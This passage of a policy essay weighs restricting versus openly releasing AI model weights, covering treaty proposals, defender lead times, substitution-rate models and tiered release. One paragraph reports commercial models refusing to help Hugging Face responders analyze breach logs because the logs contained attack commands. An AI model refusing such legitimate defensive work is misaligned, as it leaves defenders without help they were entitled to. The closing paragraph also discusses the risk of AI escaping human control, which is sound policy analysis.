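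Countries with few chips have a different objection, which is that a ban on publication could stop them from adapting future models to their own languages. A country without GPUs can still download a small model and adapt it on ordinary servers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud data centers in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. The United States and China together had 49 cloud regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world had 52. Countries with few chips would also have no veto over the rules, because the Scher draft gives one only to the United States and China.

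Political will is the most immediate obstacle. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept the agreement they propose. Webster points out that a Chinese regulation on generative AI requires equal emphasis on development and security, which leaves open what officials would do when the two conflict. American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue have discussed a narrower agreement, considering whether their governments could coordinate against AI misuse by non-state actors. Brookings has published essays by participants.

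Scher and colleagues therefore suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding restrictions as concern grows. Past arms control developed similarly. But starting gradually loses much of the benefit of acting early, which was the main reason for choosing a strict treaty.

### Preparing defenses during the lag

Toner agrees that advanced AI could help terrorists and criminals cause catastrophic harm, but thinks keeping it from them indefinitely is the wrong goal. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available. In that time, governments know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They can lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier or by modestly delaying their spread. Toner therefore supports some restriction, including the current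 practice of keeping the newest models private for a time.

GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020, illustrates why denial becomes harder. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training it cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for about a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. A government that wanted to control every model of that size would have had to supervise one developer in 2020 and 29 by 2024.

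Bernardi and colleagues divide defensive measures into those that prevent harmful use, those that stop an attempt from succeeding, and those that limit the damage afterwards. In a simple version of their scheme, the expected damage is

*E* = *n* × *p* × *d*,

where *n* is the number of attempted attacks, *p* is the chance that each one succeeds, and *d* is the damage from a success. For attacks on power grids and other critical infrastructure, agreements to prosecute hackers across borders could reduce *n*. AI-assisted network defense could reduce *p*, and spare equipment and repair plans could reduce *d*. A country that halved all three would cut the expected damage to an eighth, whichever model the attackers used.

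Many of these measures don't depend on AI. For biological attacks, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing medicines that work against many pathogens. They would also help against natural outbreaks, so the money would not be wasted if no attack came.

Kapoor and Narayanan see earlier hacking tools as a reason for optimism. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more than attackers, partly because they had better access to their own systems. But language models can also write the exploit and carry out later steps of an attack, so the comparison is only partly reassuring. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the first computer worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down major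 websites.

Scher and colleagues object that defense may never catch up in some fields. Biological weapons, for example, might remain much cheaper to use than to defend against. They accept that defenders could eventually secure all critical computer systems, but expect attackers to get capable AI first. The 2026 theft of secrets through a year-old flaw supports this expectation. If defenders had only as long to prepare as AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking, that time would have run out before the victims fixed a known flaw.

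Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, especially if several new threats arrive at once. A new technique could also make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Toner still considers preparation a better use of effort than trying to restrict access indefinitely.

Governments may also fail to prepare even when they have time. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, all of which the US government handles badly. Restricting a few AI companies is easier because the president can often act alone. But they warn that a country relying only on restriction would be very vulnerable if one discovery made dangerous models cheap to train.

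### Keeping release open

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative would make their use less visible to officials. Some users would turn to informal channels or providers outside Western regulation. Others would rely more on foreign cloud companies, which could change their terms or cut off service.

To support this, Gomes cites an American case against smugglers who moved at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. These figures show that people evade rules but are weak evidence about publication. The smugglers moved existing chips, and the employees used tools that were already public. Neither group could have obtained the weights of a model that its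 developer had kept secure.

The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face provides better evidence for openness. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that the company first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. Its staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines to examine more than 17,000 recorded events, without sending sensitive data to another company. Commey notes that hosted services could offer emergency access to identified responders, or defenders could keep a vetted, unpublished model. The incident therefore shows that some defenders need a model they control, but not that everyone should have access to it.

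Other supporters of open release make political arguments. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026) presents open-weight models as a tool for activists who oppose authoritarian governments. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority rather than leave the field to China. Good American models could attract many ordinary users, though a criminal could still choose the least restricted model available.

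Gomes does not favor unconditional release and would put controls in the chips that run the models. The chips would keep a signed record of large training runs and regularly report whether they were following the rules. The most capable models would run only on approved machines, with technical barriers against unauthorized copying. This would end open release, in the usual sense, for the models that cause the most concern. The scheme would also have little effect on models that people can already run on existing chips, which would stay in use for years without the new controls.

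The main objection to open release is that nobody can reverse it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, quoted by The Next Web, says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". A developer that waits can still publish the model later, after more tests. But waiting can also do lasting harm if defenders suffer an attack that the model would have helped them stop. So the value of waiting depends on whether dangerous groups would lack the capability in the meantime.

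### Whom restriction delays

Commey's model compares how long restriction delays attackers and defenders. When a developer withholds a model, other people look for a substitute, such as a foreign release, stolen weights or a distilled copy. The model assumes that skilled adversaries find one at a constant rate λ_S per year and that defenders do so at a rate λ_D. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is

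e^(−λ*t*).

If adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do (λ_S > λ_D), restriction gives adversaries an advantage, because on average they have the capability for longer. In Commey's main example, adversaries wait an average of about 1.05 years for a substitute and defenders about 1.43. After one year of restriction, adversaries have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute, and defenders a 50% chance. Releasing the model at the start would therefore have increased defenders' access by 50 percentage points and adversaries' by 39.

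This does not show that release is better overall. Casual attackers would seldom bother to find a substitute, so almost all of their access would come from the release. Skilled adversaries may also do more harm with a model than defenders can prevent with it. Adversaries can also be slower than defenders to find a substitute. If adversaries need five years on average and defenders eight months, release adds about 3.7 times as much access for adversaries as for defenders after one year.

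A treaty could change the rates. When one company withholds a model, attackers can wait for a competitor to publish a similar one, but a treaty that bound every capable publisher would remove that option. In a simplified version of the model, Commey finds that there can be a threshold for λ_S, with controlled access better below it and release better above it. A restriction could therefore be useful if all the publishing countries adopt it, even if it would be harmful for one country to adopt it alone. But a treaty would also slow defenders' search for substitutes, unless it gave them access in some other way.

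### Early access for defenders

One way to provide that access is to give the model to selected defenders first and publish it later. This gives them a head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate μ and the private period lasts τ years, the chance of success is

*P* = μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

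In one of Commey's cases, defenders take two years on average to deploy (μ = 0.5), adversaries need three months to find a substitute (λ_S = 4), and the private period lasts one year. Then

*P* = 0.5 / 4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)) ≈ 0.11.

The year of early access would have an 11% chance of helping. Extending it indefinitely would barely raise that chance, because *P* can never exceed one in nine (11.1%). If defenders could deploy in three months on average, the same year would help about half the time.

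Deployment includes everything between finding a flaw and getting users to install the repair. AI can speed up the search for flaws, but it may be less help to a hospital that cannot take its machines offline to install repairs. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws found with AI and passes them to the organizations that need to fix them. Commey notes that the announcement gives no figures on repair times or harm prevented, so it doesn't yet show that deployment has become faster.

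Commey also scored four release policies by subtracting each one's expected harm and lasting losses from its benefits. The table shows each policy's score in the main example (higher is better) and how often it came first across 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Score in the main example | Share of combinations where it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for defenders, then release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
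| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The combinations are not weighted by likelihood, so the shares are not probabilities. When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, controlled access came first in 32.3% of cases, almost level with safeguarded release at 33.4%. With a narrower range, the share for controlled access fell to 7.7%. In the main example the best private period was 1.72 years, but this is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, and the paper warns against treating it as a recommendation.

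All the rates in Commey's model are assumptions. The model also treats the groups' searches as independent, which rules out a leak that gives everyone the same AI model on the same day. AISI's measured lag cannot supply the rates, because it compares the release dates of models, while the rates describe how long particular groups take to obtain a substitute they can use. A criminal gang might start using a new model within a day, and a small hospital might never use it. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips for running Kimi K3, and few small defenders have that many.

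The model is most useful for showing which measurements would matter. Commey's list of missing measurements includes the time each group needs, the number of attackers that only an easy public release would enable, and how often closed models block legitimate defensive work.

### Release according to tested risk

Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposed in July 2025 that developers release models in tiers according to evidence of their safety. Most models could remain public. If a model exceeded a risk threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, after applying for access much as they do for medical data from UK Biobank. Other users could work with the model in a controlled environment without receiving the weights. If no form of release were safe, the developer would have to keep the model closed.

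This would preserve most of the benefits of openness, since the restrictions would apply only to models that tests found dangerous. Anthropic, a prominent seller of closed models, accepts part of this reasoning. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Anthropic could benefit commercially if strict tests kept its competitors' best models off the market, so companies like it should not set the thresholds.

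Tiers would need common tests, which did not exist when Özcan and colleagues wrote. They compare Claude Opus 4, a closed model that Anthropic had flagged as a possible aid to weapons development, with an updated DeepSeek-R1 that was already public. By July 2025 the updated R1 scored higher on a general index. That index doesn't measure help with weapons, so the score does not prove that R1 was as dangerous, but nobody had put both models through the same published test for that danger.

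Experts can also reach different conclusions by testing different things. Özcan and colleagues describe two 2025 reports on biological misuse. The US National Academies focused on specialized design tools and found that these could not produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. RAND examined general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert performance in biology. Both thought an attacker would still need considerable expertise, but a treaty body that relied on RAND would probably set stricter tiers. Özcan and colleagues suggest permanent specialist panels, like the OPCW's scientific advisers on chemistry, to keep such judgments up to date.

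Verified access has a security problem too, because every laboratory that downloads the weights can leak them, as happened with Meta's first Llama model. If 20 laboratories each had an independent 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 18%. For the most dangerous models, letting laboratories work in a controlled environment therefore seems much safer than sending them copies.

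Another weakness is that a model's tier can only become looser. If researchers discover a year after publication that a small amount of extra training makes a model dangerous, officials cannot move it into a stricter tier. Testers would have to leave a margin for future improvements, and nobody knows how large it should be. Like any rule on safeguards, tiers would also have to bind all the leading publishers. Tiered release would therefore need much of the political agreement that a stricter treaty needs, though governments would have to give up far less.

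### The facts in dispute

The first disagreement is about how long restriction could delay attackers if every major publisher complied. Kapoor and Narayanan expect nonproliferation to delay them by a few months at most, while supporters of a strict treaty hope for years. The measured lags cannot settle this because they all come from a period without such a treaty, when developers were free to publish and competed to do so.

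The second is how quickly defenders can turn access into protection. Toner's strategy and any early-access scheme depend on this speed. Governments could measure it without a treaty by recording when defenders received a model, when they had a tested repair, and when most users had installed it.

People also disagree about whether some attacks will always be easier than defense. Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that controls on materials and DNA orders can do much to contain biological risks. The hacking and extortion cases described earlier provide little evidence either way, because defending a network is so different from stopping an epidemic.

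Gomes's argument depends on what people would use if they lost access to new open-weight models. Some might accept a supervised service, while others might keep using an older model or find a less visible provider. A company that wants cheap software would probably choose differently from a gang hiding from the police, so an average across all users would not help much in judging the danger.

Supporters of tiered release assume that tests can reliably estimate the most that attackers will later get out of a model. Scher and colleagues are much more doubtful that anyone can predict dangerous abilities. Developers could check the tests by comparing what attackers had achieved with a model a year or two after its publication with what the testers had predicted.

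The deepest disagreement is over how likely AI systems are to escape human control. Toner argues for adaptation only as a response to misuse, and is much less confident that societies could adapt to machines more capable than people. Scher and colleagues designed their draft treaty mainly to prevent a loss of control, and argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify it. Someone who accepts that figure could reasonably give up many years of progress in general-purpose AI to reduce the risk, but someone who considers the chance negligible would find it hard to justify the treaty's restrictions by their effect on crime and terrorism alone.
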